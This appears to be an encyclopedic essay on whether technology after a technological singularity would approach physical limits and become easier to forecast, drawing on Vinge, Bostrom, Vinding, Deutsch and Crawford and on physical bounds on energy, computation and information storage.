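# Physical limits and predictability of technology after a technological singularity

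## What is claimed about technology after a singularity

A technological singularity is a hypothetical period in which machines more intelligent than humans drive technological change far faster than before. Writers who take the idea seriously disagree about what would follow. Some hold that no one today can predict what technology would be like. Others expect technology to plateau as it nears the limits set by physics and as the cheapest materials and easiest discoveries run out. They think technology would then be easier to forecast than it is now.

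Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction novelist, gave the first view its best-known form. In *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, Vinge (1993) predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He argued for a sudden speed-up by analogy with human evolution. Animals often adapt no faster than natural selection allows, but humans can solve many problems thousands of times faster by trying things out in their heads. Machines that ran such trials at much higher speeds would leave humans behind in the same way, and they could build still smarter machines on a shorter time scale. Vinge thought science-fiction writers had felt the consequence first. Settings they once placed millions of years ahead now seemed close, and their most careful extrapolations ended at "an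 opaque wall across the future", because minds beyond human comprehension would be in charge after that point.

In 1998, the economist Robin Hanson invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's idea of a singularity for *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*. Thirteen did, and Vinge answered them. Some of the commenters used physics to predict what could follow a singularity. Gregory Benford, a physicist and novelist, pointed out that whoever went through one would still be bound by the laws of the universe and would not fly faster than light. The philosopher Nick Bostrom forecast that a superintelligence would colonise space in all directions at a substantial fraction of light speed. Bostrom later used the term "technological maturity" for having capabilities close to the maximum that anyone could feasibly achieve. Current work on AI also expects physical limits to apply. Forethought's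 *Three types of intelligence explosion* (Davidson, 2025) describes feedback loops in which AI systems build better AI systems, with physical limits as the ceiling on growth.

Vinge also described a plateau, but in the case where no singularity happens. If engineers never managed to automate design work, he wrote, hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s, and people would enjoy a golden age that was also "an end of progress". This plateau comes from the limits of human designers, whereas other writers who predict a plateau mean one that physics imposes on any designer, however intelligent. Superintelligence would overcome the human limits but not the physical ones, and Vinge's 1993 paper contains no argument against those. He expected developments that people had thought were a million years away to arrive within a century, which would bring technology to its physical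 limits sooner.

### What people mean by "singularity"

Part of the disagreement is about what "singularity" means. Anders Sandberg, another of the 1998 commentators, distinguished three meanings. In a *transcension*, humans augment themselves or upload their minds into computers, and so become something completely different and unknowable. An *inflexion point* is the moment when the S-shaped curve of progress stops steepening and begins to flatten. A *prediction horizon*, or wall, is a point in the future beyond which, its proponents say, present forecasters can foresee nothing useful.

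Bostrom distinguished three claims, which he called *Verticality* (technology develops extremely fast), *Superintelligence* (minds of greater than human intelligence come into being) and *Unpredictability*. He considered Unpredictability a very strong claim because it means that people know little about the world after a singularity and also have no way of finding out. He thought Vinge seemed to believe all three. If Verticality and Superintelligence came true but Unpredictability failed, it would be unclear whether there had been no singularity or one that Vinge had misdescribed. Bostrom thought it unfortunate that people had included Unpredictability in the definition, since this discouraged them from thinking further. If the definition mentions only superhuman machines and fast change, whether the world afterwards is unpredictable remains a question that can be tested.

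The plateau view is compatible with most of these senses. An inflexion point on an S-shaped curve is where growth starts to slow towards a plateau; on the logistic, the simplest such curve, it comes at half the final level. Verticality is also compatible, since faster growth would only reach a ceiling earlier. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) contains a present-day version of verticality, a century of technological progress in just a few years. Growth to infinity would conflict with a plateau, but Vinge said in his 1998 reply that he had never meant that anything becomes infinite. Superintelligence concerns who does the inventing and has no bearing on whether there is a ceiling. Transcension is compatible with a plateau except in the versions where humanity's successors learn to rewrite the laws of physics, which would leave no fixed limits to approach.

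The main opposing claims are that technology after a singularity is unpredictable and that the singularity is a horizon beyond which we cannot forecast. Both conflict with the idea that forecasting gets easier. They also conflict with asserting today that technology will approach physical limits after a singularity, because that is already a forecast past the horizon. If no such forecast can be reliable, nobody can have good grounds for the assertion, even if it happens to be true.

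Hanson saw no sharp horizon and thought the future would become gradually harder to foresee, as it usually does. Vinge conceded much of this. His intuition still favoured the strong version of the claim, but he considered a milder version very credible, in which progress in a superhuman world would be qualitatively different from past progress and less knowable. The milder version is compatible with physical limits and the exhaustion of cheap resources, but whether forecasting would become easier remains in dispute.

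### Whether a singularity has begun

The singularity is still a hypothesis, and leading researchers write about it as a possibility. The most prominent recent statement is GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* (28 September 2026), whose authors include the machine-learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark. They argue that AI systems that do AI research could compress years of AI progress into months or less. They regard such an explosion as far from certain, according to Olson's *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself* (2026), because shortages of computing power, tasks that resist automation, diminishing returns or slow training runs could prevent it.

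Part of their evidence is a figure from Anthropic, where AI systems completed 26% of internal AI research and development with only high-level supervision in August 2026, up from 1% five months earlier. This is a fast rise, but only within one company's AI research. A singularity would need machines more intelligent than humans and a speed-up across technology at large, and the figure is not direct evidence of either. Experts disagree about the speed-up in AI research. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* cites a guess by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the recent acceleration at Anthropic. It also cites the writer Ramez Naam, who argues that AI still automates only short stretches of research and that returns to research diminish. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds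 the alarm*, expects much faster gains in the next year or two.

Some people say the singularity has happened. Van Rooyen (2026), in *SA experts split on whether the singularity has begun*, reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, is one of them. The two South African experts in the article agree on the test for a singularity but disagree on whether the world has passed it.

### Three claims and what connects them

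The plateau view contains three claims, and a person can accept one while rejecting the others.

1. The bounds claim: technology approaches its physical bounds.
2. The depletion claim: easily reached resources run out. These are the matter, energy and discoveries that cost least to obtain, so people tend to use them first.
3. The forecasting claim: technology becomes easier to forecast than it is now.

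A *physical bound* is a maximum or minimum that the laws of physics set for every possible design. For example, a caller's voice takes at least 18 milliseconds to travel from London to New York, because the straight line between the cities, through the Earth, is about 5,400 kilometres long and no signal travels faster than light.

An *effective limit* is the best performance that engineering can reach in practice with given materials, time and cost, short of the physical bound. Real transatlantic calls travel through glass fibre on the sea floor. Light moves through glass at about two-thirds of its speed in empty space, so a signal would take roughly 28 milliseconds to cross even if the cable followed the shortest surface route. Hollow-core fibre, which carries light mostly through air, could reduce the delay to about 19 milliseconds. Changing the material changes the effective limit but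 not the physical bound of 18 milliseconds.

*Predictability* is how much better a forecaster can do than giving all outcomes equal probability, for a stated question, date and forecaster. Michael Nielsen, a physicist who also commented in 1998, defended much the same idea, that an event can be predictable without being certain. One common score for rain forecasts is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counting rain as 1 and no rain as 0, so a lower score is better. Somebody who says 50% every day scores 0.25. A forecaster who says 80%, on days of which 80% turn out wet, scores 0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.16. The same forecaster would lose most of this advantage when asked about one particular day next year, keeping only what can be inferred from the local climate. Predictability also depends on the list of outcomes. If the list is "dry, drizzle, downpour"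 instead of "dry, wet", equal probability means a third each, and the same knowledge can give a larger or smaller improvement over it.

The bounds claim implies the forecasting claim only under further assumptions. Forecasters must know where the bound lies, so known physics must be right and someone must have worked out what follows from it. Engineers must want the capability enough to keep pursuing it. The effective limit must be close to the physical bound, and the forecast must be about the quantity that the bound constrains.

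If all of that is true, the argument is strong. If today's best machines fall short of some bound by a factor of a million, a forecaster who knows only that future machines will fall somewhere in between has six orders of magnitude (factors of ten) to cover. Once machines come within a factor of ten of the bound, only one is left. But if engineering stalls at an effective limit somewhere in the middle, knowing the bound doesn't help much in predicting where.

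Depletion would also help forecasters by slowing technological change. As easily obtained resources run out, each advance becomes harder, and one decade's technology becomes a better guide to the next decade's. This requires a fairly steady slowdown, with no discovery that suddenly opens up a new, easily obtained supply.

The depletion claim is also hard to reconcile with the bounds claim. Cheap resources may run out while technology is still far below what physics permits. Technology would then level off at a height that depends on costs, so nobody could calculate it from physics alone. Holding both claims requires assuming that the resources within reach are enough to carry technology most of the way to its bounds.

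Even if both claims are true, forecasting may get no easier. In data compression, for example, there is a mathematical minimum to the average length of a file that preserves all the information from a given source. As a compression program approaches that minimum, the typical length of its files becomes easy to forecast, but the individual ones and zeros become harder to forecast because any remaining pattern would allow more compression. Similarly, many different machines might perform within 1% of the same bound, and a forecaster who knew their performance would still not know which of them people had built.

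Vinge based much of his forecast on the "amazingly steady curve" of progress in computer hardware. A plateau is not obviously easier to extrapolate than a steady slope, so it might make quantities that already follow a reliable trend little or no easier to predict than they are now.

### Which forecast, and whose

Arguments about predictability after a singularity go wrong when two people have different forecasts in mind, for example when one means technology and the other means society. Knowing the minimum energy for a computation does not help anyone predict who will own the computers. Nielsen thought that people could learn a good deal from physics and computer science about the constraints on even a dominant AI. He was unsure whether anyone could say much about how social, political and economic institutions would evolve, and he noted how badly such forecasts do within existing societies.

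Forecasting an end state is also different from forecasting the path to it. It is easy to predict the temperature a cup of coffee will reach if it stands on the table overnight, but hard to predict how the coffee will swirl as it cools. Bostrom offered a forecast of the end state for civilisation, suggesting that if the creators of the first superintelligence give it their own values, the world is likely to settle into whatever arrangement contains the most of what they valued. He added that even a forecaster who knew those values might find it hard to compute what the arrangement would physically be. In other cases the path is easier to forecast than the end state. Extrapolating a steady trend may work well for the next five years without showing where the trend will stop.

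Predictability also depends on when the forecaster lives. Alexander Chislenko, a writer on AI and also one of the thirteen, preferred "Concept Horizon" to "singularity" because a horizon depends on the observer. He expected rapid change to outrun the understanding of unaugmented humans, while research conglomerates might come to predict the whole system better than any of their predecessors had. In that case, Vinge's wall applies to people forecasting now, and the claim that forecasting becomes easier is also correct, but for people living on the plateau. The plateau view contradicts Vinge only if it helps people forecast from the present. It is most likely to do so for the end state of technology, where forecasters can use a physical limit instead of knowing everything that happens in between.

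## Whether technology has a final state

A forecast of technology's end state assumes that technology has one. In *The Future of Humanity*, Nick Bostrom (2009) made this assumption explicit as the *technological completion conjecture*, which proposes that if "scientific and technological development efforts do not effectively cease", then someone will eventually obtain "all important basic capabilities that could be obtained through some possible technology". A technology is possible in this sense if it is consistent with physical laws and material constraints, whether or not anyone knows how to build it. Bostrom counts any useful information that people can pass on as technology, so the conjecture covers bookkeeping and sorting algorithms as well as tractors.

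The conjecture is conditional on continued effort. It does not predict that this effort will continue, set a date, or imply that anyone will use the resulting capabilities. Bostrom's version covers only capabilities that are "important" and "basic", which makes it weaker than a common summary of it. EA Forum's *Technological completion conjecture* extends it to every capability that the laws of physics allow. That broader version would fail if even one trivial capability were never developed, whereas Bostrom's allows such gaps as long as the important basic capabilities are obtained.

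Bostrom's full definition of *technological maturity* requires capabilities that give a civilisation close to the maximum feasible economic productivity and control over nature. Since a mature civilisation only has to be close to this maximum, it might go on refining its technology slightly for ever. The feasible maximum is the effective limit rather than the physical bound.

Bostrom compares research effort to sand poured into a large but finite box, whose volume represents all the basic capabilities that possible technologies could provide. Pouring in one spot makes the sand pile up there first, but the box eventually fills if the pouring continues. Similarly, he thinks research funding affects the order in which capabilities arrive but not which ones eventually do. A neglected capability may come by an indirect route, or general progress may make it so easy that it takes very little effort.

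### The argument for a final state

The reasoning behind the conjecture has four premises.

1. The laws of physics are fixed.
2. Useful capabilities have maxima under those laws.
3. People, or whatever succeeds them, keep searching for better technology.
4. The search finds the maxima or comes near them.

If all four are true, technology ends up close to its maxima. None of them mentions a singularity. A singularity would speed up the search for better designs, but it wouldn't add a reason for a maximum to exist. Bostrom draws the singularity as the steeper of two curves that both rise far above the present human condition. Suppose finding near-best designs would take 10,000 years at today's pace. Research a thousand times faster would find the same designs in ten years. More intelligent designers might also solve problems that humans never could, which would make the search more likely to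 succeed.

The philosopher Magnus Vinding makes a related case in *What might we infer about optimized futures?* In an *optimized future*, nobody can make further practical improvements to technology in key domains such as computing, travel and materials. He doesn't count better designs that would be impractical, such as those requiring extreme energy levels. He calls optimized futures plausible, meaning at least somewhat probable, perhaps more than 10% likely.

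His theoretical reason is that agents with goals want to achieve them efficiently, so they will keep improving their tools as long as the improvement is worth the effort. His empirical reason is that humans have done this throughout history. People wanted cheaper energy and faster transport, and technology advanced although hardly anyone was aiming at an end state. This record is good evidence that demand persists while large gains are available, but weaker evidence that it would persist close to a limit, where the gains would be small.

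Vinding also argues that such futures are worth studying because the futures with the most sentient beings are probably optimized ones, and civilisations run by humans, AI or aliens might all converge on them. Few people have examined what a civilisation with optimized technology would do. He suggests that if technology will reach much the same state anyway, people who want to influence the long term may achieve more by improving values and institutions than by speeding technology up. That advice holds only if technology does converge, and each premise of the argument for convergence is open to challenge.

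### Fixed laws and maxima

Physicists may be wrong about where the limits are. Vinding replies that any hidden potential in physics would presumably be discovered eventually and then run out too, so there would still be limits, only further away. He thinks the claim that there are no limits at all is stronger and less grounded in evidence.

The history of physics supports both sides. The physicist David Deutsch (2012) recounts in *Constructor Theory* that in the 1920s, energy seemed to disappear during beta decay, a form of radioactivity. Wolfgang Pauli guessed that an unknown particle was carrying the energy away, and the particle soon became indispensable to nuclear physics. The law of conservation of energy survived, and so did the ban on perpetual-motion machines. But other experiments on beta decay led physicists to abandon parity invariance, the principle that the laws of physics are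 the same for mirror-image processes. New physics can therefore preserve a limit or remove it. Vinding's reply works only if discoveries that raise the limits eventually stop, or raise them by less and less.

Some processes have a simple maximum. Three molecules of hydrogen and one of nitrogen can make at most two molecules of ammonia, whatever the catalyst, because no atoms are left for a third. Other processes have a limit that nobody can reach. Deutsch calls a task possible if the laws of nature set no limit, short of perfection, on how accurately a device could perform it and how well the device could retain that ability. A factory that makes one faulty part in a million could be replaced by one that makes one in a billion, and then by one that makes one in a trillion. The fault rate cannot go below zero, but there is no best factory because a better one is always possible. This is a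 problem for the idea of a final machine but not for technological maturity, since one fault in a trillion is already close to none.

Total output has a maximum only for a given amount of time, material and energy. Two factories make twice as much as one, so a civilisation whose machines had stopped improving could still increase its output by building more of them.

### Whether the search continues

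*Constructor Theory of Probability* (2015) points out that a possible task may never happen, because nobody may ever build the device that performs it. Bostrom's conjecture therefore depends on continued effort, which a catastrophe could end. He cites the philosopher John Leslie, who put the chance that humanity fails to survive the next five centuries at 30%, and the astronomer Martin Rees, who gave humanity no better than even odds of surviving the twenty-first century. Bostrom warns of publication bias, since people who think the danger is severe are more likely to write books about it. Unless machines carried on the work, extinction would falsify an unconditional forecast that technology will reach maturity, but not Bostrom's conjecture, which applies only if development continues.

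Recoverable collapses would only delay the outcome. If civilisation kept rising and falling, and each cycle had a 1% chance of ending the pattern, the chance of the pattern lasting 500 cycles would be 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%. The pattern could end in either extinction or lasting progress.

Humanity might also decide to stop developing technology. Bostrom doubts this, because the decision would have to bind every country and underground group for tens of thousands of years. It would also have to come about without tools such as mind control or global surveillance, which might themselves transform the human condition. But that last requirement applies only because he was asking whether technology could level off before such a transformation. A government could use advanced surveillance to freeze technology well after the transformation and well below the physical maxima. Bostrom allows that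 a very stable political system of this kind might preserve its status quo. Deliberate restraint is therefore a more serious threat to completion than Bostrom suggests when he discusses the plateau, particularly if a singularity leaves one group in control.

People might also lose interest because they have enough. Jason Crawford, founder of the Roots of Progress Institute, argues against this in a 2025 chapter of *The Techno-Humanist Manifesto*. He writes that people judge what is enough by what they grew up with. A family in 1800 with food in the larder and firewood for the winter felt it was doing fine, although most people then lived in what we would call extreme poverty.

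Demand for a particular improvement can disappear, even though demand for technology in general may well be insatiable. Two of Crawford's own examples show this. Concorde proved more than fifty years ago that supersonic passenger flight was possible, but the idea then stalled for lack of updated technology and a profitable business model. Energy use per person in the United States and Europe has been flat since the early 1970s. Physical limits caused neither stall. Vinding's argument allows for such stalls, since he expects progress only while it is cost-effective. If a motor already turns 99% of its electricity into motion, a perfect one would cut the electricity bill by only 1%, which might not cover the cost of the research.

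### Whether the search succeeds

Bostrom names two ways the conjecture could be false even if effort never stops. A technology might be too difficult for any amount of work to produce, or people might be able to develop it but never do so.

Bostrom thinks a long series of difficult steps would only delay progress. A real barrier would be something like having to build an enormously complex system that tolerates no errors, and that engineers can't develop by trial and error or assemble from separately tested parts. He considers it unlikely that such barriers block every route to a radically different human condition. This answer is less convincing for the completion conjecture, which concerns *all* important basic capabilities, because one such capability whose only route is blocked would refute it.

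A search can also settle on a good design and never leave it. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), Deutsch explains that when a gene is adapted to a function, few if any small changes would make it perform better. A process that works only by small improvements will stop there, even if a very different design would be far superior. In the human eye, for example, nerve fibres run in front of the light-sensitive cells and leave a blind spot where they pass through the retina. Octopus eyes have no such blind spot, but hundreds of millions of years of natural selection have not rewired the eyes of vertebrates. Engineers, unlike natural selection, can use theory to jump to a very different design, but their factories, standards and trained staff suit the current one, which makes switching expensive.

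Trying every possible design isn't feasible either. A machine whose designers face 300 yes-or-no choices has 2³⁰⁰ possible versions, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. A computer that checked a trillion of them every second would need about 6 × 10⁷⁰ years. Even if Bostrom's box is finite, filling it could take far longer than anyone has.

If engineers know the physical limit on a design's performance, they can tell how much improvement remains without searching through every alternative. A design that reaches 99% of the limit leaves little room for improvement. If nobody has worked out the limit, a design that has stopped improving might be the best possible, or engineers might have failed to find a better one.

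### The frontier of best designs

Even an exhaustive search might not end in a single best technology, because people want several things at once and often have to trade some of one for more of another, such as speed for energy efficiency.

Suppose a vehicle travels 100 km at a steady speed and air resistance is the only force it must overcome. That force is roughly *kv²*, where *v* is the speed and *k* depends on the air and the vehicle's size and shape. Energy is force times distance, so a journey of length *d* takes energy *kv²d*. The journey time is *t = d/v*, so the energy is *kd³/t²*, and halving the time quadruples it. The table compares an ordinary vehicle (*k* = 0.3 kilograms per metre) with an imaginary best possible one (*k* = 0.15).

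| Speed | Journey time | Energy, ordinary body | Energy, best body |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 km/h | 167 minutes | 3 megajoules | 1.5 megajoules |
| 72 km/h | 83 minutes | 12 megajoules | 6 megajoules |
| 144 km/h | 42 minutes | 48 megajoules | 24 megajoules |

Replacing the ordinary body with the best one saves energy at every speed, so everybody benefits. After that, the only way to save more energy is to arrive later. The combinations in the last column lie on a *frontier* of best designs, which economists call a Pareto frontier.

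Physics determines the frontier but not which point on it people will choose. If energy costs *p* per joule and a traveller's time is worth *w* per second, each metre travelled at speed *v* costs *pkv²* for energy plus *w/v* for time. The total is lowest when *v³ = w/(2pk)*. If the traveller's time becomes eight times as valuable, the best speed doubles, even though the laws of physics and the vehicle's shape stay the same.

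Real aircraft involve the same kind of trade-off, although the simple formula does not hold near the speed of sound. Crawford cites figures of 15.8 passenger-miles per gallon for Concorde and roughly 33 to 54 for slower airliners of its era, which means Concorde used between two and three and a half times as much fuel per passenger. Running vehicles through an evacuated tube would avoid most of the drag, but construction cost would then be a third thing to minimise.

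The frontier tends to include more designs as the number of goals grows. If 1,000 designs are scored at random on two unrelated goals, on average about 7 will be unbeaten, meaning that no other design scores higher on every goal. With five goals, the average is about 157. Real scores are not random or unrelated, so these numbers only illustrate the tendency.

Vinding accepts that there may be trade-offs, and expects advanced civilisations to converge on the same "narrow frontier of optimal designs", if not on a single design. It is uncertain how narrow this frontier would be, because people want many different things from a machine. A civilisation at the frontier could also keep moving along it as its preferences changed. Its vehicles might become faster in one century and more energy-efficient in the next, without any advance in engineering ability.

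### Deutsch and Crawford on unending progress

In the introduction to his book, as quoted in The Marginalian (2011), Deutsch says that progress is unbounded and need not end in catastrophe or completion.

He nevertheless agrees with part of Bostrom's position. He argues that every physical transformation is either forbidden by the laws of nature or achievable by someone with the right knowledge. His reasoning, quoted in *Travelling at the speed of light*, is that if technology could never achieve some transformation, whatever anyone knew, that fact would be a testable regularity in nature. He says all regularities in nature have explanations, and the explanation of this one would be a law of nature or a consequence of one, so the transformation would be forbidden.

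If the argument is sound, nothing that physics permits is permanently too difficult, which removes one of the two ways Bostrom says the conjecture could fail. But the argument assumes that every regularity has an explanation, which is open to doubt. Even if that assumption is true, a technology can be achievable without anyone finding the necessary knowledge in time or looking for it.

Deutsch rejects completion because he thinks knowledge can never be complete. In his view, even the best explanations contain mistakes, and solving a problem leads to better problems. In the interview *The Infinite Optimism of Physicist David Deutsch*, he told the science writer John Horgan that he did not believe in a final theory of physics, and guessed that deeper theories would always reveal still deeper problems. Horgan was unconvinced, and his earlier Scientific American article *Is David Deutsch's Vision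 of Endless Understanding Delusional?* had described the hope that science will keep making the world more comprehensible as wishful thinking gone too far.

Neither the history of physics nor experimental testing can settle whether there is a final theory. Past theories have revealed deeper problems, but this does not prove that every future theory will. If physicists did find the final theory, no test could confirm that it was final, because a theory that has passed every test so far might fail the next one.

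Crawford also denies that there is a final state, though his argument is mostly about what makes a good life. He writes that a static utopia could never be achieved and that people wouldn't want one anyway. He says that nothing in the universe stands still, including the stars and the mountains, and that human life is a process of growth. He prefers Kevin Kelly's idea of "protopia", a condition that gets a little better each day. But constant change doesn't imply constant improvement, since things can also change by getting worse.

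Crawford grants that some capabilities have a ceiling. He notes that James Watt's steam engines had tolerances of a tenth of an inch, that ball bearings now have tolerances of 80 nanometres, and that the ultimate limit to precision is the single atom. He puts the improvement so far at more than five orders of magnitude, but his figures give about four and a half, a factor of about 32,000. Neighbouring atoms in steel are about a quarter of a nanometre apart, which leaves room for a further improvement of roughly 300 times. He also thinks mathematics might soon be "in essence, completed", and imagines people in the far future answering every question about the universe. His claim of an unlimited horizon is about human striving and does not require any particular machine to improve for ever.

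### Bounded performance and unbounded novelty

Much of the disagreement disappears if performance has a ceiling but the supply of new things to know and make does not. Fixed rules can have endless results, as in one of Deutsch's examples of universality, the ordinary way of writing numbers, where ten symbols and a rule about their position are enough for any whole number. Mathematics seems to be inexhaustible in a similar way. Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that any consistent set of axioms that a computer could list, and that covers ordinary arithmetic, leaves some questions undecided, so answering every question open today would not complete the subject. Vinding makes a similar point about technology: civilisations with practically identical hardware could still run very different software in pursuit of different goals.

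Performance can also improve endlessly under a ceiling. If the first advance covers half the distance to a bound, and each later one covers half of what remains, advances can continue forever without passing the bound. This requires the gains to shrink quickly enough. Gains of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on also shrink, but their total eventually exceeds any number. Deutsch's deeper theories would refute the plateau view only if they kept raising the maxima by amounts whose total grows without limit. A theory could explain far more than its predecessor without raising any maximum.

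Technology can produce novelty forever only if the memory available to it can grow without limit. Deutsch discusses a cosmology in which the universe collapses and its inhabitants think faster and faster, storing their memories in ever smaller volumes, so that for them it lasts forever. Later observations of distant supernovae, however, showed that the expansion of the universe is accelerating. Bostrom describes a general result that a closed system with finitely many states must eventually come to rest or repeat itself. If a civilisation can only ever use a finite amount of memory, this result applies to it and novelty must end, though not soon. Even a memory of 300 bits, passing through a trillion states a second, could run for about 6 × 10⁷⁰ years without repeating a state.

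## Physical bounds on computing, energy and travel

Physics limits how many bits a kilogram of matter can store, how many operations it can perform per second and how much energy it can release, no matter who designs the machine. Physicists calculate these limits from a few constants: the speed of light *c* (3 × 10⁸ metres per second), the reduced Planck constant *ħ* (1.05 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds), which sets the scale of quantum effects, and Boltzmann's constant *k* (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin), which relates temperature to energy. Some of the calculated limits hold for any machine that obeys known physics, but others have turned out to have exceptions.

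### Energy and speed

Matter at rest contains energy *E = mc²*, so one kilogram holds 9 × 10¹⁶ joules, about 25 billion kilowatt-hours. Nobody could extract more than this from a kilogram of fuel, because no mass would be left. Fusing hydrogen into helium releases less than 1% of it. The rest is hard to extract because protons and neutrons do not normally turn into radiation. *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects* (Sandberg, 1999) mentions one speculative method, feeding matter to a tiny black hole that would return the mass as radiation.

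Accelerating a spacecraft of mass *m* to speed *v* takes at least (γ − 1)*mc²* of energy, where *c* is the speed of light and γ = 1/√(1 − *v²/c²*). At half the speed of light, this is 15% of the energy in the spacecraft's own mass. At 99% it is six times as much as that mass contains, at 99.9% it is 21 times, and it grows without limit as *v* approaches *c*. Particle accelerators routinely confirm the formula. Protons in the Large Hadron Collider carry about 7,000 times their rest energy, which by Newton's formula would give them more than 100 times the speed of light, but they travel about three metres per second slower than light.

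The light-speed limit is less restrictive for travellers than for the people they leave behind. A ship flying at 99% of light speed to the nearest star beyond the Sun, 4.2 light years away, would arrive after 4.3 years by clocks on Earth, but its passengers would age only about seven months. People on Earth would wait eight and a half years after the launch to hear of its arrival. At speeds even closer to that of light, travellers could in principle cross the galaxy in a lifetime.

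### The cost of erasing a bit

In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, showed that erasing information produces heat. Lloyd gives the argument behind this result in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*.

1. Erasing a bit means setting it to 0, whether it was 0 or 1 before.
2. The microscopic laws of physics never turn two different states into the same state, so the difference between the two starting points must survive somewhere. If no other part of the computer records it, it passes into the surroundings, for example into the motion of air molecules.
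3. The surroundings now have twice as many possible microscopic states, which raises their entropy by *k* ln 2.
4. At temperature *T*, that increase in entropy corresponds to heat of at least *kT* ln 2.

At 300 kelvin, roughly room temperature, erasing one bit takes at least 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. At 3 kelvin, about the temperature of empty space, the minimum is one hundredth of that. These figures assume that the bit was equally likely to be 0 or 1. If another record already holds the bit's value, a computer can reset the bit without using energy. *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation* (Markov, 2014) reports that experimenters confirmed Landauer's principle, which sets this minimum, in 2012.

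Landauer's argument applies only to operations that lose information, whereas the mathematician John von Neumann had earlier supposed that every logical operation must produce heat. An AND gate loses information because an output of 0 could have come from any of three pairs of inputs. A Toffoli gate can compute AND without losing information. It passes two bits through unchanged and flips a third only if the first two are both 1. If the third bit starts at 0, it ends as the AND of the other two. Applying the gate again restores the original bits.

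In 1973 Charles Bennett, also at IBM, showed that any computation could consist entirely of reversible steps like this. A reversible computer fills its memory with intermediate results, but it can copy out the answer and then run backwards, which returns the memory to its initial state without erasing anything. The method needs more memory and somewhat more time than ordinary computing.

Reversible computers would still produce some heat, because they make errors. Correcting an error loses information by turning several possible wrong states into one right state. Reilly and Lloyd (2025), in *Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers*, calculate that for a small error rate ε, the minimum heat per step grows as ε log(1/ε). If one operation in a million goes wrong, the minimum heat per operation is about 47,000 times less than Landauer's figure for erasing a bit. Engineers can reduce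 it further by making errors rarer. Thermal noise flips a bit with a probability proportional to e^(−*B/kT*), where *B* is the energy barrier between 0 and 1, so raising the barrier from 20*kT* to 40*kT* makes such errors about 500 million times rarer. A computer also has to erase some of the data it takes in from the outside world, because it cannot reverse the events that produced the data.

Landauer's bound sets a firm minimum energy for erasing information, but no fixed minimum for a computation. It is unclear whether large reversible machines are practical. Markov describes superconducting circuits that ran at 4 kelvin and dissipated less than Landauer's threshold, but as of 2014 they apparently did not scale to large sizes.

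### Operations per second

Energy also limits computing speed. In quantum mechanics, a system can combine several energy levels at once, and each level oscillates at a frequency proportional to its energy. The system changes as the levels drift out of step. In the simplest case, it combines two levels equally, at energies 0 and 2*E*, so its average energy is *E*. After a time *πħ*/2*E*, the levels are half a cycle apart and a measurement can perfectly distinguish the system's new state from its original one, which amounts to flipping a bit.

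Margolus and Levitin, in *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution*, proved that a system's average energy *E* above its lowest level limits how quickly it can change into a fully distinguishable state. Suppose the system has probability *pₙ* of being found at energy *Eₙ* above that level. After time *t*, its overlap with its starting state is *S* = Σ *pₙ* e^(−*iEₙt/ħ*), which starts at 1 and must reach 0 for the two states to be fully distinguishable. Since cos *x* ≥ 1 − (2/π)(*x* + sin *x*) for every *x* ≥ 0, substituting *Eₙt/ħ* for *x* and averaging over the levels shows that the real part of *S* is at least 1 − 2*Et/πħ* plus 2/π times the imaginary part. When *S* is 0, both parts are 0, so 2*Et/πħ* ≥ 1, or *t* ≥ *πħ*/2*E*.

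A system can thus flip back and forth between two states at most 2*E/πħ* times a second. For a long sequence of different states, the maximum rate is half that, about 3 × 10³³ per second per joule. Splitting the energy between many processors does not raise the total, because each one then runs proportionately slower. In *Computational capacity of the universe*, Lloyd applied the same bound to the whole universe and calculated that it could have performed at most 10¹²⁰ operations so far.

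The theorem is solid, and the review *Quantum speed limits* (2017) lists several independent proofs. Noise makes the limit harder to attain. *Systems that saturate the Margolus-Levitin quantum speed limit* (2025) shows that a system with a nonzero probability of being in each of its possible states can never run at exactly the maximum speed. The step from the time for a flip to the speed of a computer is open to challenge. In *The fundamental limit on the rate of quantum dynamics* (2009), Levitin and Toffoli took a change to a fully distinguishable state as the elementary step of computing, and so described their refined version of the theorem as a limit on any information-processing system. Landauer distrusted quick arguments from energy to speed, and thought the trouble began when people published them.

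Jordan (2017), in *Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy*, found a counterexample. His theoretical quantum computer has a clock that records how many steps it has completed. The clock's state is a broad wave, spread over roughly as many steps as the whole program contains, rather than a sharp position that moves from one step to the next. A broad wave needs little energy, and it overlaps heavily with its own earlier positions as it moves, so the machine passes through only about three fully distinguishable states, however long the program. The total running time is comparable to the minimum time for a single flip at the same energy. The operations still happen in the right order because the uncertainties in their timing are correlated.

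Jordan concluded that energy alone does not limit computing speed. A bound also needs limits on how densely a machine can pack information and how fast signals can cross it. In his construction, the clock needs an extra quantum bit for every step, so the machine grows with the program. The formula 2*E/πħ* remains a firm limit on complete flips but is less firm for useful operations.

### Information in a region

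The physicist Jacob Bekenstein found a limit on how much information a region can contain. Roughly, the limit arises because a particle of light inside a region of radius *R* must have a wavelength that fits, which requires an energy of at least about *ħc/R*. A total energy *E* is therefore enough for at most about *ER/ħc* such particles, and the number of bits they can encode is of the same order. The exact bound is 2π*ER*/(*ħc* ln 2) bits, or 2.6 × 10⁴³ bits per kilogram of mass per metre of radius. Sandberg notes that, by this formula, a proton could encode at most 44 bits.

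Black holes are thought to reach the Bekenstein bound, but ordinary systems fall far short of it. For one kilogram in a one-litre sphere, the bound is about 1.6 × 10⁴² bits. Lloyd estimated the real capacity at 2.13 × 10³¹ bits, lower by a factor of about 75 billion, by counting the states available to the same energy as radiation.

### Lloyd's one-kilogram computer

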